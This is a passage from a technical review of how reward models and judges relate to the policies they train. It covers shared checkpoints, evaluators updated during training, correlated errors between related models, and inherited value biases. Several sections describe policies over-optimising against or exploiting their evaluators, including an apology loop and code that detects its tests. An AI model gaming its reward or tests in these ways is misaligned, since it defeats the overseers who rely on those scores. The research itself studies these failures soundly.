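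PPO may also have moved the policy toward answers that the Llama-based models scored inaccurately. Best-of-16 selection can shift the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, whereas PPO can shift it much further. Far from the labelled answers, a reward model's scores depend on feature weights in its head that the labels left undetermined. These weights differ by chance between starting checkpoints, and the Tulu-based models may have happened to get less harmful ones. The reward curves would help to distinguish this explanation from low variance. If the variance was too low, the reward model's score should have barely risen during PPO, but if the policy was exploiting the reward model, the score should have risen without any improvement on the tests.

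The Llama-based models may also have steered the policy towards Llama's writing style. Malik and colleagues gave reward models eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that each group of reward models ranked its own family's answers somewhat higher than the other groups did. This tendency has little effect in best-of-16 selection, because Tulu writes every candidate. In PPO, the policy can change its style to suit the reward model, which may increase its reward without making its answers more correct.

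Starting from the same checkpoint as the policy was not enough for good results, since the two Tulu-based reward models with labels only on other prompts did worse than the nine good ones. It may not be necessary either. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 policy improved by an average of 9.0% over 20 benchmarks when trained with the reward model POLAR-7B. The paper uses the same reward models with several different policies, so not every policy can have shared a starting checkpoint with its reward model. But POLAR also compares each answer with a reference answer, and this extra information may have made up for a different starting checkpoint.

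### Poor fit despite a common start

A reward model can fit its policy badly even when both come from the same model. *It Takes Two* (2024) built both from LLaMA2-7B and trained ten versions of each on different amounts of data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Better policies and better reward models improved the results of reinforcement learning only up to a point. To find out why, Lu, Shen and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 questions from two of the policies and asked people which answer in each pair was better. Their best reward model disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs (35% according to the abstract), compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

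The reward model did much better at separating reference answers from worse ones on the same kind of questions, so its difficulty was with the policies' own answers. Using a larger LLaMA2 model did not help. Agreement with people was 60.5% with 7 billion parameters, 60.7% with 13 billion and 60.4% with 70 billion.

These policies had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the poor fit existed before that training could cause any lag. Part of it may only reflect how hard the comparisons were, since two answers from fine-tuned copies of one model are often close in quality, and people may disagree about them too. The 60% figure is at the bottom of the 60 to 75% range that Lambert and Calandra give for reward models in general.

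Lu and colleagues also propose a way to measure the fit on each prompt. In simplified form, it is

M = Σ P(y)·ε(y)

M is the sum of P(y)ε(y) over the answers that the reward model overrates, where P(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y and ε(y) is the size of the error. An answer that the reward model overrates by 2 points and the policy writes 1% of the time adds 0.02 to M, while a 0.5-point error on one it writes 20% of the time adds 0.1. When Lu and colleagues removed the fifth of the prompts with the worst fit, reinforcement learning results improved by 4.5%. Removing a random fifth had no significant effect.

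They calculated the probabilities with the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, so M describes the fit only at the start of training. Training then makes overrated answers more common. If the answer with the 2-point error goes from 1% to 30% of the policy's output, its contribution to M rises from 0.02 to 0.6, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write short stories in runs of about 460 steps. At each step, a generative judge with fixed weights compared pairs of stories the policy had just written, and a DPO update made the preferred ones more likely. A separate 32-billion-parameter reference judge, trained on Reddit readers' votes, also compared stories from different points in the run. Raychev and colleagues turned both judges' verdicts into Elo ratings.

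In one run, the policy evidently over-optimised against its judge even though both were apparently built from the same released checkpoint, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 502. A drop that large means the reference judge would pick the earlier version's stories over the later version's about 85% of the time. The ratings are noisy, and a comparison run gained 128 points in ten steps, but the 301-point fall was more than twice as large.

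Relative size seems to have mattered more than a common checkpoint. With the same 4-billion-parameter judge, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their best reference ratings near the end of the run, even though they must have started from different checkpoints than the judge. A policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130. Raychev and colleagues also trained judges that gave a verdict without any reasoning. Among these, the judge of the same size as the 4-billion-parameter policy was the most likely to share its starting checkpoint, but it produced the lowest peak rating. The policy peaked at 1,488 with that judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. These ratings are on a different scale from the 803 and 502.

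The judges' accuracy on fixed pairs of stories again poorly predicted how useful they were in training. The judges that reasoned were more accurate than those that didn't, but produced lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. One checkpoint of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3%.

However, the reference ratings may not match human readers' opinions. The reference judge is a Qwen3 model that gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may favour policies trained by judges of the same kind. When another Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained without reasoning in 42, which is close to chance. In one run that the reference judge rated well, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line.

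### What the starting checkpoint supplies

A reward model inherits abilities from its starting checkpoint. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several checkpoints on the same combined preference data. Those built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B reached 64.9 on the benchmark, those from Tulu 3 8B SFT reached 68.2, and those from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 72.8. A reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6 on the mathematics questions and beat reward models ten times its size.

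A checkpoint's weaknesses also carry over to the reward model. The later Tulu checkpoints are better than the supervised one in most areas but worse on safety. The reward models built from them showed the same pattern, scoring about 86 on safety, compared with 89.8 for the one built from the supervised checkpoint.

From the first training batch, a reward model can use the distinctions its starting checkpoint already makes, and it needs labels only to learn how much each should count. It does not inherit distinctions the policy learns later, even if engineers retrain it from the original checkpoint, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Starting the new reward model from the latest policy instead would supply those distinctions directly, along with any flaws the policy had learned from the old reward model.

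## Experiments that update the evaluator along with the policy

A reward model initialized from the policy's checkpoint and then frozen can't acquire anything the policy learns later, so several groups have tried updating the evaluator during the run. An update can give the evaluator the policy's current weights or activations (sharing), refit it to recent outputs (renewal), or add new information about which outputs are good (new labels). Most published systems do at least two of these at once, so a gain over a frozen evaluator doesn't by itself show that sharing helped.

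Two methods from 2024 update the evaluator along with the policy, but only one uses the same model for both. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues had one language model write several answers to each prompt and then score them. They trained it to make the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, then used the updated model for both jobs in the next round. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang and colleagues kept a separate reward model and trained it further, without labels, to adapt it to the policy's changing outputs. Neither method collected new human judgments as the policy changed. In self-rewarding training, the model's judging can also lag behind its answering, and progress then levels off, a weakness that *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as well recognised.

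### Reading the policy's current activations

Huang and colleagues share activations but no weights. In R2M, their system, a frozen trunk with 8 billion parameters reads each answer and produces one vector, h, at the final token. The policy supplies a vector pᵢ for every token of the same text. A component called *cross-attention* then extracts what is useful from the policy's vectors:

aᵢ = exp(mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ), where mᵢ = (hW_q)·(pᵢW_k) / √d

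c = (Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢW_v) W_o

The four W's are matrices of learned weights, and d is the length of the vector hW_q, here 2,048. That vector works like a search query, and tokens whose vectors match it well get a large share aᵢ. The shares add up to 1. The last matrix, W_o, converts the weighted sum into the reward model's format.

The scoring head's input is ωh + (1 − ω)c, where h is the reward model's own representation and c comes from the policy's activations. The weight ω starts at 1, so the policy's activations initially have no weight. It then falls along a cosine curve to a floor (0.6 when the policy is LLaMA3-8B), which it reaches about 44% of the way through the run. The reward model's own representation thus keeps most of the weight throughout.

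At each step of chat training, the policy writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts and the reward model scores them. The RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) algorithm updates the policy by comparing each answer's score with the average for the other seven. Huang and colleagues then re-fit the cross-attention and the head on the policy's latest activations for these answers.

The experiments tested the chat policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges whether the policy's answer beats a reference answer, and the win rate is corrected for length. They also included a smaller policy, Pythia-2.8B, trained to summarise forum posts. GPT-4 compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

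| Reward model used with RLOO | Chat win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Policy's activations added, no re-fitting | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Noise in place of the activations | 25.4% | not reported |
| Extra training on preference labels before the run | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Head alone re-fitted at every step | 31.0% | 66.9% |
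| Full R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Giving the reward model access to the policy's activations without re-fitting it made it worse than a frozen reward model, and about as bad as giving it noise did, because the cross-attention matrices hadn't been trained to use the activations. Re-fitting only the head, without sharing activations, raised the score on chat by 2.6 points but lowered it on summaries by 8.4.

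The full R2M method beat head-only renewal by 3.5 points on chat and 14.7 on summaries, so the policy's activations seem to have added to the gains from renewal. Extra capacity is a less likely explanation because the run with noise had the same added component, although the noise itself may have hurt performance. The methods ranked in the same order when GRPO replaced RLOO, with chat win rates of 29.5% for a frozen reward model, 32.0% for head-only renewal and 35.6% for R2M. The order also held for a policy from another family, Qwen2.5-3B, although R2M's gain over the frozen reward model shrank to 2.9 points with RLOO.

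None of this shows whether the activations helped because they were current. Huang and colleagues did not test R2M with activations from a frozen copy of the original policy, which would also give the reward model a second network's representation of each answer but would contain nothing the policy learned during the run. If R2M did equally well with those activations, its gain would come from the second representation and not from keeping up with the policy. They did find that the policy's activations for the same answer differed markedly between stages of training. The reward model probably needed some re-fitting just to keep interpreting them correctly, but the activations could change this much without representing any new concepts.

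Their accuracy test also doesn't show whether the reward model became better at judging what the policy was writing by the end of training, because it used a fixed set of stored answers. On 1,024 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, the frozen reward model agreed with the labels 72.3% of the time. Adding activations before any re-fitting lowered agreement to 68.3% with the Qwen policy and 69.2% with the LLaMA3 policy. By the end of training, agreement had risen to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively. Testing for the other improvement would require labels on the policy's own outputs from late in training.

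### Training on the evaluator's own scores

The improvement in accuracy is surprising because R2M re-fits the reward model without outside labels. It takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest in each group of eight, treats them as a preference pair, and uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss to push their scores further apart. If the reward model scored a function that detects its tests higher than an honest attempt, training on that pair widens the gap.

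Such training can still help, because a model is more often right about extreme pairs than about close ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 between two scores corresponds to a 62% chance that the higher-scoring answer is better, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance. If the scores are roughly calibrated, most of the labels on the extreme pairs are correct. The head can learn from those pairs which of the policy's activations go with good answers, and use them to judge closer pairs that it used to get wrong. This would explain how accuracy could rise by five or six points without new labels, although nobody has tested the explanation on R2M.

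Part of the gain may come simply from sharper scores. The re-fitting loss also has a term that makes the scores within a group less even. When Huang and colleagues trained with this term alone, without preference pairs, the chat win rate was 31.5%, an improvement over the frozen reward model about half as large as the full method's. Razin and colleagues proved that a policy learns faster from scores that separate its answers clearly, which may explain much of this improvement.

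Self-labelled pairs can't settle an undetermined value, though, as one of Huang and colleagues' runs shows. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies, and the policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. Huang and colleagues also sorted answers by hand into over-optimised and normal ones, and the policy's activations differed quite clearly between the two groups. The average similarity was 0.67 between two over-optimised answers, 0.75 between two normal ones and 0.45 between one of each.

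The policy's activations do contain a sign of over-optimisation that an evaluator could use, but people had to decide which answers were bad. In a run that labels its own pairs, the apologetic answer gets the top score and wins its pair. Re-fitting then gives the newly available feature a positive weight when it should be negative, so sharing would make the reward model's mistake more precise.

Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem in R2M's favour. It bounds a frozen reward model's average error by C plus a term for how far the policy's outputs have drifted. For R2M, C is multiplied by √(1 − γ), where γ is the cosine similarity between the blended representation and an ideal one that reflects people's true preferences. With γ = 0.5, C shrinks by about 29%. However, self-labelled training doesn't guarantee that γ is above zero on the outputs where the scores are wrong, and the actual error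 may not fall even if the bound does.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) similarly object that self-labelled pairs risk reinforcing the judge's biases. They require every label to come from something other than the judge's scores.

### Copying the policy's weights into the judge

A more direct way to update an evaluator is to overwrite it with the policy. *DCRL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy while a second copy of the same model scores the policy's answers in text. After every epoch, the policy's weights replace the judge's. The judge never trains on judging, but Sun and colleagues expect it to improve because they regard reasoning and evaluation as parts of one underlying ability.

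The judge also uses a three-layer rubric. The top layer contains fixed principles, for instance that correctness matters more than style. The middle layer contains rules for a subject, such as mathematics, and changes only when the subject does. The bottom layer contains tactical rules, which the judge rewrites during training using recent scoring examples, the average advantage and the policy's accuracy on its training problems.

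On three of the ten benchmarks, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in five attempts was as follows:

| Benchmark | Before training | Frozen judge without a rubric | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlyBench (olympiad mathematics) | 10.7% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| CodeContest (competitive programming) | 17.3% | 32.6% | 36.8% |
| BBEH (varied reasoning) | 9.0% | 32.3% | 35.1% |

These gains could come from the copied weights, the rubric or the rewriting, since the frozen judge had none of them. The ablation doesn't separate them either, because one variant replaces the rewriting with a static reward model and the other replaces the judge with fixed rules. Sun and colleagues would have needed one run that copies the weights but keeps the rubric fixed, and another that rewrites the rubric for a judge with frozen weights. The method also uses outside information. The rewriting depends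 on accuracy figures that come from known answers, and the example prompt for the judge describes running the program as the primary signal and the judge's score as an auxiliary reward.

Sun and colleagues measured the similarity between policy and judge in two ways. Both are standard tools for comparing networks. Suppose we take n answers and record a list of numbers for each one from the policy and another from the judge. We put the policy's lists into a matrix P and the judge's into a matrix R, with one row per answer, and subtract each column's average. *Linear CKA* (centred kernel alignment) is then

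CKA = ‖PᵀR‖² / (‖PᵀP‖ · ‖RᵀR‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each list has only one number, it is the squared correlation between the two models, so a correlation of 0.8 gives a CKA of 0.64. With longer lists it measures how far the two models agree about which answers resemble each other.

*Procrustes distance* compares shapes. We scale P and R to the same overall size, rotate or reflect P until it fits R as closely as possible, and measure what is left:

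distance = min over Q of ‖PQ − R‖

Here Q can be any rotation or reflection. A distance of 0 means that the two sets of points have exactly the same shape. (Sun and colleagues also divide by √n.)

Both measures ignore rotations by design, so they are a poor test for a misread feature. The 60-degree rotation that reversed a head's ranking in the linear example would leave CKA at 1 and the distance at 0. CKA can also fail to show that the judge lacks a concept. If the policy has two uncorrelated features that account for 90% and 10% of the variation, and the judge has only the larger one, the CKA between them is still 0.994. A rare flaw such as unsafe simultaneous use could easily account for far less than 10%.

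The measures in DCRL compare text rather than activations. Sun and colleagues converted the policy's solutions and the judge's written verdicts into TF-IDF vectors, which count words and give rare ones more weight, and then compressed the vectors. A high CKA therefore means that solutions with similar wording tend to get verdicts with similar wording. The similarity was generally higher, and the distance lower, in the DCRL runs than in runs with a static judge. But a judge that quotes more of each solution would also produce this result, and a rewritten rubric might too.

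Comparing the two models' activations would not have shown whether the evaluator's verdicts were good. Right after the copy, the models have the same weights, so they produce the same activations for the same text, however bad the verdicts are.

Sun and colleagues' main theorem relies on this fact. It measures the gap between the policy's distribution over lines of reasoning, p, and the judge's, r, and bounds it:

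KL(p‖r) + KL(r‖p) ≤ 2Lδ

In this formula, δ limits how much one rewrite can change the rubric, and L limits how strongly the judge reacts to that change. In the proof, copying reduces the gap to zero, and only the new rubric can widen it again. The proof therefore covers only the moment after the copy, not the following epoch, in which the policy trains and the judge is not updated.

The theorem also bounds the judge's disagreement with the policy, but anyone worried about errors needs a bound on its disagreement with the truth. A judge that shares all of the policy's blind spots satisfies the theorem's bound most easily.

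### One model and old preference labels

In URPO, Lu and colleagues use one set of weights as both policy and evaluator at every step, but they also keep training the model on preference labels. Each batch for their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, can mix three types of data: mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program can check, preference data with answers that people or AI models have already ranked, and open-ended instructions without labels.

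For the preference data, the model reads several answers and writes a score for each. Its reward is Kendall's τ, which compares the order of its scores with the known ranking:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / number of pairs

Four answers make six pairs, so getting five pairs right and one wrong earns (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For an open-ended instruction, the model writes eight answers, reads them all in a single prompt and gives them scores, which become the rewards. Lu and colleagues leave out open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps so that the model learns to judge before its scores are used as rewards.

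The model keeps training on the old labels while its weights change. Like re-fitting a head on old labels, this should keep the model's use of familiar features accurate, but it can't determine a value that those labels leave open.

The model was tested as a judge on RewardBench, a fixed set of answer pairs. The table shows its average score over the four categories and its scores in two of them.

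| Training of the judge | Average | Hard chat comparisons | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B base model) | 57.22 | 46.60 | 50.84 |
| Checkable problems and self-judged instructions | 62.39 | 48.90 | 62.91 |
| Preference labels and self-judged instructions | 84.70 | 71.71 | 85.30 |
| Preference labels and checkable problems | 85.15 | 73.68 | 84.88 |
| Separate generative judge, preference labels only | 83.55 | 63.82 | 86.84 |

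The labels made by far the biggest difference. The model in the second row shared all its weights with the policy and changed at every step, but it scored only about five points higher than an untrained one. Replacing the checkable problems with preference labels raised the score by 22 points.

Lu and colleagues emphasise a smaller difference, the shared model's 85.15 against 83.55 for the separate judge. That run had no self-judged instructions, so the model judged stored answers and never its own. The result shows that one network can learn both jobs without becoming a worse judge, but not that a judge can stay accurate as the policy it scores changes. That might have happened with the full mixture, but Lu and colleagues give no RewardBench score for it.

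They credit the 1.6 points to reasoning skills that carry over to judging, but the category scores don't fit this explanation well. The shared model gained almost ten points on hard chat comparisons but scored two points lower than the separate judge on reasoning. The mixture without checkable problems also did slightly better on reasoning than the one with them.

The policy trained on URPO's full mixture also improved, scoring 44.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 for a policy trained with the separate judge, and averaging 35.66 instead of 32.66 on mathematics tests. Most of the mathematics gain remained without self-judged instructions, when the average was 35.03. Practice at ranking answers seems to have made the model better at solving problems, so the useful transfer was from evaluator to policy, as in Phasic Policy Gradient. The self-judged instructions mattered more for chat, where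 the score without them was only 31.43, but training with the separate judge gave nearly the same chat score as the full mixture. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, URPO again did better than the separate judge on chat, by 2.5 points, but its mathematics average was no higher.

### New labels without shared weights

J-Zero tests the opposite case, in which the judge gets new labels but shares nothing with the policy. Chu and colleagues train a *Challenger* that writes tasks, a *Solver* that answers them, and the judge. The Challenger and Solver start from the same checkpoint, Qwen3-4B in the main runs, but have separate weights. The judge is the same Llama-based reward model that Huang and colleagues used for chat, and it doesn't read either model's activations. In each round, the Challenger trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the Solver scores badly, the Solver trains for 15 steps to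 score well on them, and the judge trains for 8 steps on new preference pairs.

The labels on these pairs come from how the models produced the answers. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer assembled from smaller pieces counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. For example, given a request to plan a family's week in Paris, the Challenger might split the task into transport, hotels, activities and restaurants. The Solver handles each piece, and the Challenger combines the results.

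Chu and colleagues checked the labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. Claude agreed with 87.9% of the Solver-over-Challenger labels in the first round, falling to about 66% later as the tasks became harder for both models. It agreed with only 21.1% of the labels on assembled answers in the first round and with fewer than half until the fourth, but later with 70 to 80%. The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of label, so by this measure only about 55% of its labels were right in the first round and around 70% in the late rounds.

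Even so, the updated judge trained a better Solver than a frozen one did:

| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8 billion parameters, updated | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3 billion parameters, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3 billion parameters, updated | 52.62 | 22.33 |

With the larger judge, the frozen version kept pace with the full system for the first three rounds and then levelled off, while the full system improved through all ten. Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver had reached the limit of what a frozen judge could distinguish. Lag would produce this pattern, but the labels on assembled answers also became mostly right in the fourth round, which may explain some of the timing. On open-ended tasks, the small frozen judge beat the large frozen one by 3.2 points, about the same as the gain from updating.

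The judge's average accuracy also rose on RM-Bench, a fixed external benchmark for reward models, from 92.61% to 93.95%. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs in which the better answer is plainly written and the worse one is more elaborate, where accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. On pairs where the better answer is more elaborate, accuracy fell slightly, from 97.40% to 96.66%. The judge apparently came to rely less on polish. A policy can easily exploit a judge's bias toward polish, so this change may matter more than the small rise in the average suggests.

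J-Zero is therefore good evidence that an evaluator can stay useful for longer without sharing anything with the policy. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from renewal alone, because no run re-fitted the judge on its own scores. The closest comparison is Huang and colleagues' head-only renewal, which helped on chat but hurt on summaries.

The method is also limited by its labels, which indicate only that the Solver answers better than the Challenger and that dividing a task helps. More rounds won't change this. If the assembled program and the single-attempt one both keep a private copy of the customer records, the pair's label doesn't indicate whether that is acceptable.

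### The case for keeping the judge fixed

Updating the evaluator can change which behavior the policy is rewarded for. If the coding model spends a week learning to write long explanatory comments because the judge scores them highly, and the next version of the judge gives short ones higher scores, much of that training is wasted. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't affect RLOO or GRPO, which use only the differences between scores, but a critic would have to relearn its predictions.

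Kong and colleagues updated the judge only between rounds of their chemistry training, partly to keep the training target from changing within a round, and the models still made progress. On paired tasks such as predicting a reaction's products and working out the ingredients from the products, performance in both directions kept improving over four rounds. Progress was less steady when the models generated their own training data. Kong and colleagues also weighted a fixed chemical check so heavily that an invalid molecule could never outscore a valid one, whatever the judge's score. They didn't test a continuously updated judge, so their results don't show that one would have failed.

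A fixed judge also makes progress easier to attribute. If the coding model's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 over a month in which the judge changed too, the programs may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Engineers can separate the two effects by running the new judge on the programs from the start of the month. If these now score 0.65, 0.15 of the rise comes from the judge and 0.05 from better programs, at least by the new judge's standards. Engineers still need outside labels to find out which judge is right.

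This problem affects R2M, whose higher reward curve Huang and colleagues treat as a sign of more effective training. But the reward model was changing during the run, and its training widened the gaps between scores, so the curve can't show whether the answers got better. The win rates are much better evidence because they don't depend on R2M's reward model.

Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *CoEvo*, argue against training a judge because a model's judgment of its own work lags behind its ability to produce it, and judges from the same base model tend to err together. Their 8-billion-parameter model learns to trace faults to their causes, for example from a low air temperature back to a cold coil and then to a stuck valve. All its rewards depend on a fixed rule engine, which checks each step against written constraints and returns "pass", "violation" or "abstention". When two of the model's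 attempts contradict each other, a debate between them has to identify the constraint that would settle the matter, and the engine then checks it. The trained model's reasoning was correct 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the best proprietary model they tested.

Such an engine can't drift, and the policy can't change the engine's verdicts by changing its own weights. The engine also handles a missing concept better than a reward model, which scores every program even when it lacks the relevant concept. When a step falls outside the engine's rules, the engine abstains and gives no reward. But it never acquires a concept on its own. Before it could check for private copies of customer records, someone would have to decide whether they are acceptable and write a constraint.

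## Measurements of errors shared by related models

Zhang and colleagues avoided a learned judge partly because judges from the same base model tend to make the same mistakes. The strength of that tendency matters for any plan to share a checkpoint or a trunk. Most researchers who have measured it compared models that had finished training, so their figures apply to a policy and an evaluator at the start of a run, before reinforcement learning changes which mistakes the policy makes.

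### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. It is the probability that the two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when each draws an option according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same ability would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has n options, then

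c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers those where both happen to pick the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated models would, and a κ of 1 means they always give the same answer.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they choose the same wrong option on 8 of those 10 questions, they agree on 78 questions and κ is 0.37. If they choose different wrong options on all 10, they agree on 70 questions and κ is 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether each model was right, so it is 0.375 in both cases.

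Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges overrate models that resemble them. They took 8,707 difficult questions that work with or without answer options. They measured the similarity between each of 9 judges and 39 other models on the multiple-choice versions. The models also answered the questions in free text, and each judge marked those answers right or wrong without seeing a reference solution.

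The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge marked correct, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects ability, since strong models resemble strong judges and also deserve better marks. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The effect also extended to similar models outside the judge's family, so a judge from a different family may not be independent. Goel and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. To show cause, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

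They found a related drawback when one model's labels train another. Four small models labelled the training data for three larger ones on 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, with larger gains on tasks where they were less similar to the labeller (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap). Part of the gain came from knowledge that only the labeller had. On questions that the labeller answered correctly but a copy of the larger model trained on the true labels did not, the models trained by the labeller were right 42% of the time. A labeller with the same knowledge as its student could not have supplied those answers. However, the training was supervised and the labels were fixed, so the larger models could not search for the labeller's mistakes.

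### Common developer or high accuracy

Choosing an evaluator from another developer may help less than it used to. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its own band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. These models all predate February 2025, so current models may be more similar to each other or less so.

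Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, separated the two influences with a regression. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, against 13% for random guessing among the wrong options. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60% against 33%. The regression then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair added to its agreement:

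| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Hugging Face, two models from the same company with the same architecture agree on their errors about 14 percentage points more often than unrelated models do. Two unrelated models show about the same increase if both are two standard deviations more accurate than average. On HELM, accuracy affects agreement much more than sharing a company does. But part of the accuracy effect may come from questions with wrong options that are nearly right. Kim and colleagues note that accurate models may choose these options more often without sharing a deeper flaw.

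Neither of the first two rows measures lineage directly. Two models can have the same architecture, or network design, without sharing any weights. Two of Meta's Llama models do have a common origin, since one adds vision to a related text model, and they gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Developers who want an evaluator with independent errors would do better to measure the overlap than to rely on company names.

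Kim and colleagues also used each model in turn as a judge, with its answers serving as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it couldn't solve. If a policy becomes more accurate than a frozen judge of this kind, it loses reward on some of the problems it has just learned to solve.

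### Reward models from different pretraining runs

Multiple-choice tests measure a model's knowledge, but a reward model must also learn how to score responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a reward model's error comes from its pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

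On held-out preference data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the 3-billion-parameter ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when they had to pick the best of 64 new summaries. Two reward models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 43% of the time, and two from different runs did so 26% of the time. (Random picks would match 1.6% of the time.)

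Reward models from the same pretraining run also shared overestimates. When one of the large models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 higher on average than random summaries. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 1.96 higher, and models from different runs scored them 1.68 higher. A developer who checked a reward model's choices with another model from the same run would therefore judge them too favourably.

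Eisenstein and colleagues went beyond fixed models by training policies with PPO. They used either one reward model or the combined score of five, and a much larger reward model then scored the results. With the smallest reward models on a chat task, halving the penalty for drifting from the original policy had these effects:

| Reward during training | Score with a penalty of 0.05 | Score with a penalty of 0.025 |
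|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five from the same pretraining run | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five from different pretraining runs | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three policies over-optimised when the penalty was weaker, but using different pretraining runs prevented most of the damage. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, scores still improved over this range for all three policies. These scores may be too high, because the larger reward model that gave them had learned from the same preference data. Judgements from a PaLM 2 model without that training showed more over-optimisation.

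Reward models from five separate pretraining runs still shared some errors. On the chat task, about half of the answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the group favoured these changes, so averaging their scores couldn't correct them. The models had learned from the same labels and generalized from them in the same wrong way, so the developers would have needed different labels as well as different weights.

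These experiments show that evaluators with a common origin share errors. They don't measure how many of those errors a policy from the same checkpoint would make, because the policies tested did not start from the reward models' checkpoints.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model's starting checkpoint also affects which answers it favours to questions with no correct answer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading open reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

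On 27 versions of the prompt that asked for something good, Llama-based reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed on another 27 versions that asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever. In one pair of models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the top answers for the greatest thing ever were forms of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

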